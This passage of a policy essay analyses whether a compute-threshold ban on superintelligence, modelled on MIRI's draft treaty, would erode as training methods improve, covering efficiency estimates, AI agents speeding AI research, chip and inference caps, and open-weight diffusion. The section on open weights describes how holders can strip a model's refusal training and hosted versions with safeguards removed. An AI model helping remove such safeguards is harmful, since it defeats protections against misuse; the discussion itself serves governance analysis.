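People with few chips can still gain a lot from better methods, because that last figure is for 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s get through in about a second. The same chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3,360 at roughly that scale. Someone with a legal, undeclared cluster is a small developer by 2026 standards, but has as much compute as a notable developer had in 2023.

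A ban depends on how much a new method that cuts the compute needed tenfold at 10^26 FLOP would cut it at 10^24 or 10^22, which these experiments did not measure. The largest networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and their study covers no methods after 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho and Denain's team thought that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but lacked the data to test this.

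Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, came closer to measuring what someone with few chips and no access to company secrets could have gained. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

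Patel and Han suspect that good data matters more to small models, which have little capacity to spare on useless text. They think better designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since such runs are prone to break down. If so, developers limited to small runs still benefit from progress, but more slowly and mainly from better data.

The estimates differ enough to change what a drafter should expect. Applied to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, they give these times:

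| Estimate | g | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, public data and recipes in small runs | 1.9 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training | 2.1 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training | 2.8 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), models with the best methods | 9 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
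| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 16 to 60 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 2.2 to 3.3 |

The longest times are probably too long for abilities such as programming and mathematics, because they come from studies that ignore reinforcement learning. The shortest times assume that the trend from 2023 to 2025, when reasoning models arrived, will continue for several more years. The right-hand column is the more speculative of the two. Ho and Besiroglu's team warned that they had found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern improvement.

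Companies' private figures could mislead drafters too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how with a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of 3.3. If it had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the new model would have been weaker, and the 2025 methods could have matched it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

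A ban would hold training compute constant, so the lower number applies. With Davidson's figures, the compute needed would take 5 years to fall a hundredfold instead of 3.8. He considers the bias small in practice, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time.

The first premise of the erosion argument, that a fixed limit permits more capability each year, could be false in theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Better methods then help only a developer whose compute exceeds A. If a limit held T fixed, capability could never exceed T², however good the methods became. The gains that Patel and Han found in small runs suggest that the real world is some way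 from this extreme.

The same paper suggests that the past may be a poor guide. Growing budgets may have led researchers to develop methods that suit large runs. People limited to small runs would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit those, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Who gains when methods improve

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given standard. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that were already ahead, can train a better model with the same money.

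The performance effect makes an open race less alarming than the access effect alone would suggest. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a small cluster uses 5 × 10^23, and both have the same methods. If g is 3, the small developer matches each of the company's achievements 4.8 years later, and this gap stays constant because better methods help both. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies, where governments can watch for them. The rest of the world has a few years to prepare and can use the stronger models to do so, for example to find and repair software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the biggest spenders can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time.

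A ban that stops the leaders from advancing removes this protection but leaves the access effect in place. The company would keep the model it trained with 10^26 FLOP but could not legally train another on that scale. The small developer could match that model after 4.8 years and would then pass it. Developers who obeyed MIRI's limit would also be improving, but with 10^24 FLOP each they would have only twice the compute of the small cluster, which would give them a lead of about eight months.

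If g is 3, the owner of a hidden site large enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP could match the company's old model after 2.1 years, half the time that law-abiding developers would need. MIRI is unsure that intelligence services could find a site of that size. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability under a ban could therefore be someone in hiding, whereas in an open race it would probably be a large and well-known company.

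Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect when a technology has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and others could catch up. Unlike a natural ceiling, a legal one limits only the developers who obey it.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more people own an undeclared cluster. It would not let anyone own a larger one, because MIRI's draft defines its chip limit by computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $125,000 in 2029.

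These calculations are pessimistic in assuming that people evading the ban have methods as good as the leading companies'. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up, notes that leading companies may keep their best methods secret or develop methods that work only with their own systems. Smaller developers would then improve more slowly, though they would still catch up in the long run as long as shared methods kept improving at all. The g that matters most for a ban is therefore the one available to people outside the leading companies, and published estimates that rely on those companies' best models may overstate it.

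## Whether progress would continue under a ban, and whether thresholds could follow it

The second premise of the erosion argument is that methods would keep improving under a ban. Past efficiency factors come from years of growing budgets, so they are a poor guide to the pace under a ban. Companies would have less reason to pay for research they couldn't use in large models, and limits on training or chips would restrict the experiments researchers could run.

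Researchers with an idea for a better network or a cleaner dataset have to train models with and without it to see whether it helps. Research on methods therefore needs both chips and labour, and AI agents now supply part of the labour. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can test more ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two inputs in a very simple model that gives them equal weight:

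speed of progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, used the model to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. The model also gives a rough idea of what a ban would do. Suppose methods now become three times as efficient each year, and a ban cuts experimental compute to a hundredth while the same researchers keep working. Progress would fall to a tenth of its current speed, and the yearly efficiency gain would fall from a factor of 3 to 3^0.1, or about 1.12. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then come within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 42 years instead of 4.2. If AI agents multiplied the labour by ten, progress would fall only to about a third of its current speed. The yearly factor would then be 1.4, and the wait would be about 13 years.

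These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would slow progress further. They are also based on the assumption that compute matters as much as labour. Whether it does depends on how much compute it takes to test an idea.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures the compute used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training. Peter Barnett also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so he had no wish to find that compute limits are weak. For each method used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it. The total for the 2017 transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and its models were trained on a single machine with eight chips.

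Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict cap. About half of the 36 would have remained possible if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Nine of the innovations used negligible compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, and researchers can check that the answer is the same without training a whole model.

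MIRI's thresholds would have stopped even less. In Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which inspections would begin, and none took as much as 10^24. The published experiments for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep undeclared under the draft, could run them all in about three years at the optimistic speed used earlier. Among the innovations whose hardware Barnett could identify, six used far more than sixteen H100s' worth of chips at once. But all six are ways of spreading a training run over many chips, so a developer with sixteen chips has little use for them.

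The true amount of compute was higher, though nobody knows by how much, because papers usually omit failed experiments. If failures raised the total tenfold, it would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which thirty undeclared clusters could do in a year. Barnett also left out later work to confirm that a method still helps in very large models. That work can take a lot of compute, but a developer who can only do small runs doesn't need it.

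Two other gaps are harder to assess. Barnett could not include methods that companies keep secret, and he did not look at post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

The trend is more encouraging for supporters of a cap. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could slow research. The growth might mean that researchers have used up the ideas that take little compute to test, or only that they had more chips and saw no reason to use less compute. Barnett thinks the growth in available hardware explains at least part of it, and he expects that under a cap people would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods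 that suit small models.

A cap also makes efficiency more valuable. A company that can't legally train with more than 10^24 FLOP can compete only by getting better performance from the compute it is allowed. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and need support from other measures, such as legal ones.

### AI agents as research staff

Barnett's data cover a period when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far that had changed at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

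METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. METR said that it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

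METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, for AP) reported that METR also found no shortage of computing power or data that was holding Anthropic back.

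Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also included the analysis of bottlenecks, which anyone designing a ban would particularly want to see because it bears on how much research would slow if experimenters had fewer chips. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean's scheme for capping the share used for capabilities would depend on such checks.

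The public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Still, a doubling caused mostly by AI would imply a very large increase in research labour. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if only methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Labour is only one of the two inputs to better methods, so it would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

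OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. It also said that humans remain central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

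OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. In Cotra's model, agents worth 30% of the compute multiply labour by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and agents worth 40% of the staff multiply it by about 1.7. Both are far below ten. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and the two companies may differ, but the discrepancy matters for a ban because if agents multiply labour by only 1.5, the 13 years in the earlier example become 34.

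### If people can keep using existing models for research

A ban on training new models would not by itself take away the agents companies already have, and MIRI's draft lets people keep running them. Scher and colleagues intended the agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research.

That may be getting late. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

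Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went further, forecasting that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach a point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the forecast, so the uncertainty about the redacted evidence applies here too. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. If they are right, the starting date of a ban matters, because a ban that began in 2028 could leave every large AI company with an automated research staff that it could legally keep using.

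People with few chips would get much less from this. An agent can propose a hundred experiments overnight, but running them takes computing power, and so does running the agent. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, about seven months of daily use would cost as much as a cluster of sixteen H100s did in 2025, which was $500,000.

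The owner of such a cluster could run the 70-billion-weight model from the first section as a research assistant. If the chips work at a tenth of their top speed, they would produce about 11,000 tokens a second, enough for some 220 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Running that many copies would leave no chips for experiments. If the owner set aside half the chips for experiments, 110 assistants would share those eight H100s. In Cotra's model, extra assistants would then add less and less, because doubling the labour without adding compute speeds up progress by only 41%.

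This is a good reply to the fear that a lone developer would reach superintelligence in a garage, but it doesn't apply to large companies that obey the law. MIRI's compute thresholds apply to each training run separately. A monitored data centre with 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could run about 350 experiments of 10^21 FLOP every day, and the training thresholds would not require approval for any of them. To restrict these experiments, MIRI's draft would have to rely on its separate restrictions on research. Barnett describes a compute cap that would cover them by limiting the total operations someone performs in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. A cap that low would also stop most ordinary work with AI chips unless regulators exempted it.

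The second premise is therefore probably true, although progress would be slower than it is now. How much it slows would depend less on the limit for large training runs than on whether the ban also restricts small experiments and the use of AI agents.

### Lowering the threshold as methods improve

If methods keep improving, a regulator can lower the compute threshold to match. MIRI's draft allows for this. Its signatories could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards, and Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained with 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than those of 2025. To keep the permitted capability constant, a threshold that starts at L₀ has to fall to

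L₀ / g^t

after t years. Over five years, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP falls to about 4 × 10^21 if g is 3, and to 1.3 × 10^20 if g is 6.

The limit on undeclared chips has to fall at the same rate. Otherwise the owner of sixteen H100s could train a more capable model every year without inspectors knowing. With g at 3, the threshold would take less than eight months to fall below 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is what such a cluster can do in a year. The table shows the limits after five years, including for a case in which a ban has slowed research to a factor of 1.4.

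| Efficiency factor | Prohibition starts at (FLOP) | Inspections start at (FLOP) | Largest undeclared cluster (H100s) | Years until that cluster is smaller than one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 0.002 | 1.5 |

At a factor of 3 or 6, the rules would cover ordinary computers well within five years. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can perform about 1.65 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, it would take 18 days to reach a prohibition threshold of 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP and a little over four hours to reach the corresponding inspection threshold. An ordinary laptop can reach the chip limit in the last row, about 2 trillion operations a second.

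MIRI's draft does not include monitoring of computers like these. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can verify an agreement because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because leading models take thousands of them. None of this is true of gaming cards, which many millions of people own for reasons unrelated to AI. To enforce a training limit on them, a government would have to put monitoring software on private machines or search people's homes, and every other government would have to do the same. Few supporters of a ban on superintelligence intend this. The lowest practical threshold is therefore somewhere near the level at which consumer hardware could replace specialised AI chips. At a factor of 3, the chip limit reaches that level in two or three years.

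Even very low thresholds would leave some important research legal. The published experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, so a team could have carried them out under a limit of 1.3 × 10^20. That limit would also forbid much harmless work in universities, hospitals and small firms.

Regulators would also have to know the value of g, which means finding out what the best methods, including hidden ones, could achieve at the current threshold. Tests are becoming less useful for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A technical body could test new methods itself, but it would then be doing the research that the ban was supposed to prevent, and it would have to keep the results from leaking. If it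 waited for clear evidence, it would always lower the threshold too late.

Lowering thresholds works best where research has already slowed. If algorithmic progress continued at a factor of 1.4 a year, a government could keep lowering them for about eight years before the chip limit fell below a single H100.

### Limits on chip production and on inference

A government that can't monitor small clusters could try to stop people from acquiring more of them. MIRI's draft already requires tracking new chips from the factory to keep them within the monitoring system. A government could also cap chip production. Relatively few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A cap would restrict both experiments and AI agents, whatever methods were in use, and it would slow the fall in the price of computing power.

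A cap on chip production would do little in the first few years, because so many chips already exist. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026 can do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP a day, if each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The cap would take full effect only once the existing chips wore out.

A cap on AI chips would immediately raise prices for hospitals, banks and software firms, whose AI services also run on these chips. The countries that make the chips and the equipment to produce them would lose income and might refuse to join. Higher prices would also reward smugglers and encourage other governments to build their own factories. Developers might turn to gaming cards, and regulators would then have to decide whether to cap those too.

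A milder option is to let companies keep making chips but require built-in limits on how each chip can be used. Barnett mentions mechanisms that would count a chip's operations and enforce a limit, and Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from inference. These could make inspections less intrusive, but they would not help with chips made before the rule. Governments would also have to trust that nobody with physical possession of a chip could disable its mechanism.

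Limits on inference would restrict AI labour more directly. A law could ban using existing models for research on AI training methods, or cap how much inference a single customer may use without a permit. If agents have multiplied research labour tenfold, removing them would slow progress by a factor of about three in Cotra's model, which is more than a production cap would achieve for years.

Research is hard to tell from other work. An agent that speeds up a hospital's image-recognition software may use the same techniques as one that speeds up the training of language models. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to read the customer's instructions and code. A big attraction of compute limits was that nobody had to look at private data. A cap on the number of agents would also avoid this, but it would stop a drug company from running thousands of them to search for new medicines.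 Companies could evade the cap by dividing their work among many accounts. People who run open-weight models on their own chips would escape the rule if they stayed small enough to go unnoticed.

A limit on inference is probably most workable in large monitored data centres, where inspectors are already present. These are also where agents and experimental compute are concentrated enough to make research fast.

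### Expiry dates and reviews

If a ban can't stay effective indefinitely, legislators could give it an end date or require regular reviews. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with a review conference every five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A review would let governments tighten an AI ban if methods improved faster than expected, or relax it if the danger turned out to be smaller. An expiry date would also partly reassure people who fear that emergency powers over computing will become permanent.

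Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems of controlling superintelligence, which they think could take decades. They would leave decisions to a small council, at first only the United States and China, so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries would then have to accept limits on their industries that two rivals had agreed on. The two might also disagree, and if changing the threshold requires the consent of both, either could block a change while methods improve.

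A fixed expiry date has a worse drawback, because companies could stockpile chips and methods until the ban ended. If g stays at 3 for five years, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on the day after expiry would produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP when the ban began. The public would get several years of progress at once, with little chance to learn from the models in between. If the ban had slowed progress to a factor of 1.4 a year, the jump would be equivalent to about 5 times as much compute instead of 243 times. Governments could make the jump more gradual by raising the threshold in stages, with tests of the new models at each stage, but they would have to keep to the schedule while companies with idle data centres pressed them to go faster.

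Renewal clauses carry a risk too, because they give every member a regular opportunity to leave. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. A new treaty between the United States, Britain and France still limited the size and guns of each battleship, but it dropped the general limits on the number of ships and their total tonnage.

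### Preparing during the delay

The time a ban provides depends partly on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up with today's best models, though reaching superintelligence could take longer.

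Governments could use that time to prepare for the models that small developers will eventually be able to train. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will take 4.8 years before sixteen H100s can train, in one year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls by a factor of 1.4, it will take almost 16 years. Until then, defenders can use the companies' stronger models to repair software flaws, as they could in an open race. They can also replace equipment too old to repair and prepare for biological attacks, for example by improving the checks that laboratories make before selling synthetic DNA.

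These preparations cost money, and governments often put off spending on dangers that have not yet appeared. A ban might also weaken the sense of urgency, because a successful one would produce fewer of the incidents that prompt safety work. At OpenAI, for example, work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and the company linked part of the increase to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

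Such defences would help against people who misuse a model about as capable as today's best. They would help much less against superintelligence, which by definition would be better than the defenders at finding ways round them. Delaying superintelligence is useful mainly if researchers learn how to build it safely in the meantime. A ban would make some of that research harder, because researchers could study existing models but could not train larger ones to test whether a safety technique still works as capability increases. Some safety research also produces better training methods, so a government that wanted more safety research would have to accept some improvement in training methods.

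## What happens once weights are public

The third premise of the erosion argument is that weights and methods spread to people a ban does not reach, and that nobody can recall them. The premise is right that nobody can recall weights.

The developer of a closed model can cut off all access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy, and Hugging Face can take the model off its site, but the copies on other people's drives keep working, and anyone who has one can share it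 again.

Running a large open model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Users can often compress weights to about half a byte each with some loss of quality, which would reduce the total to 1.4 terabytes. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s undeclared, and those have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, slightly too little for the compressed model. But the draft limits computing capacity rather than memory, so it would also allow sixteen of Nvidia's H200s, which are as fast as H100s and have about 75% more memory. A cluster that inspectors never see could therefore easily hold a compressed copy of one of the strongest open models of 2026.

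Whoever holds the weights can also change how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, filter requests and ban abusive customers, but none of this works when people run the model themselves. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for an ordinary purpose, and standard tests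 often missed the change.

Further training can also add abilities. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's large gain in mathematics took a little over 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this training in about 15 months at the optimistic speed used earlier. The training would break MIRI's cap, but inspectors would have no record of the chips. Someone who has downloaded a model can also use it to write training text for another model. A company that sells access to a closed model can suspend customers who do this, but no one can revoke a downloaded copy.

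### Before a ban, during it, and by theft

Models published before a ban starts cannot be recalled. A government could forbid people to run them, but it would have to search private computers to enforce the rule. It can still limit how much people do with these models, because running thousands of copies or training one much further takes many chips. It can also choose when the ban starts, and each month of delay adds to the number of public models.

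Anyone who downloads one of these models during the ban benefits from the computation already used to train it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s six years, but the cluster's owner can download the trained model instead. The waiting times calculated in earlier sections assume that small developers train their models from scratch, so they are too long for abilities that a published model already nearly has.

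During a ban, developers could also publish new models that they had trained legally. MIRI's draft would allow training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission and up to 10^24 FLOP with it. Inspectors who approve a larger run could forbid the developer to publish the weights, but governments would have almost no control over the publication of models that need no approval. At first, new releases would hardly matter, because most would be weaker than models already public. But if methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 FLOP models after 4.2 years. If one developer published such a model, anyone could get it, including people without the skill or the chips to train it.

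A cap on further training has a similar weakness unless it includes training by earlier owners. If each owner could add 10^23 FLOP and publish the result, ten owners in succession could add 10^24 FLOP.

Theft is more dangerous because it could involve the best closed models. Weights can leak quickly. Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. CNAS (2024), a Washington defence think tank, notes that closed developers now spend heavily on preventing theft. A ban could make these precautions compulsory, reduce the number of copies and limit how fast data can leave a building. A file the size of Kimi K3's uncompressed weights would take more than five days to send at 100 megabits a second, which would give a security team some time to notice.

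A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would probably keep them to itself, while an angry employee might post them for anyone to download. A ban makes theft more rewarding because the best existing models stay valuable for years if nobody may train a better one. Companies have to guard them for all that time. A government could order companies to delete the most dangerous models, but the public would lose access to them too.

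### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger from published weights depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. AISI measured this gap in hacking ability. It gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

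AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few such simulations, and it warns against applying the estimate to other abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months for models in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and predicts that it will stay there, as it has for several years.

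The estimate also doesn't show whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. By July, Kimi K3 had not matched the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models scored 76%, Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

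The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attacks. The practical gap for someone planning a break-in was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. The gap is probably larger than they suggest for a race to superintelligence, because these comparisons use release dates and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

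If a ban stopped closed developers but not open ones, the open developers would catch up in about half a year at their recent pace. If it stopped both, open developers would have to catch up using only legal training runs, which would take years. How long catching up takes therefore depends heavily on whether China joins the ban, since most of the strongest open models come from there.

### Washington, Beijing and Kimi K3

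The United States has tried once to control weights directly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted all models with public weights because the department judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have a motive to steal a model when a better one was free to download. As open models improved, this second exemption would have covered more closed models.

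The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. A ban on superintelligence could not use the same design. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than the rule's threshold, and a developer could have avoided the licensing requirement by publishing its model's weights.

Moonshot revived the question when it launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the weights on July 27. The model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web design code, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Some officials had wanted to act against Chinese open models a year earlier, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They considered a trade blacklist, an official warning, new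 supply-chain rules and an order that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted the models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four.

Senior officials debated sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House also accused Moonshot of copying Fable by training on its outputs. None of the measures under debate would have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. They would have made the model harder for American companies to use, but people in other countries, and any American willing to break the rules, could still have downloaded it.

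The technology industry objected in an open letter dated July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had drawn news coverage, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask the government not to prohibit open weights, and to fund computing power and shared data for researchers and startups.

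Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the servers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, also had a commercial interest. A former Commerce Department official told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. The administration backed down and turned to making American open models more competitive. Its voluntary scheme for testing new models before release expressly exempts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

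Beijing may go further with draft export controls, published on October 16, that cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would apply to deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not to foreigners using a model over the internet. Models with 2 trillion or more weights, including Kimi K3, could face restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper.

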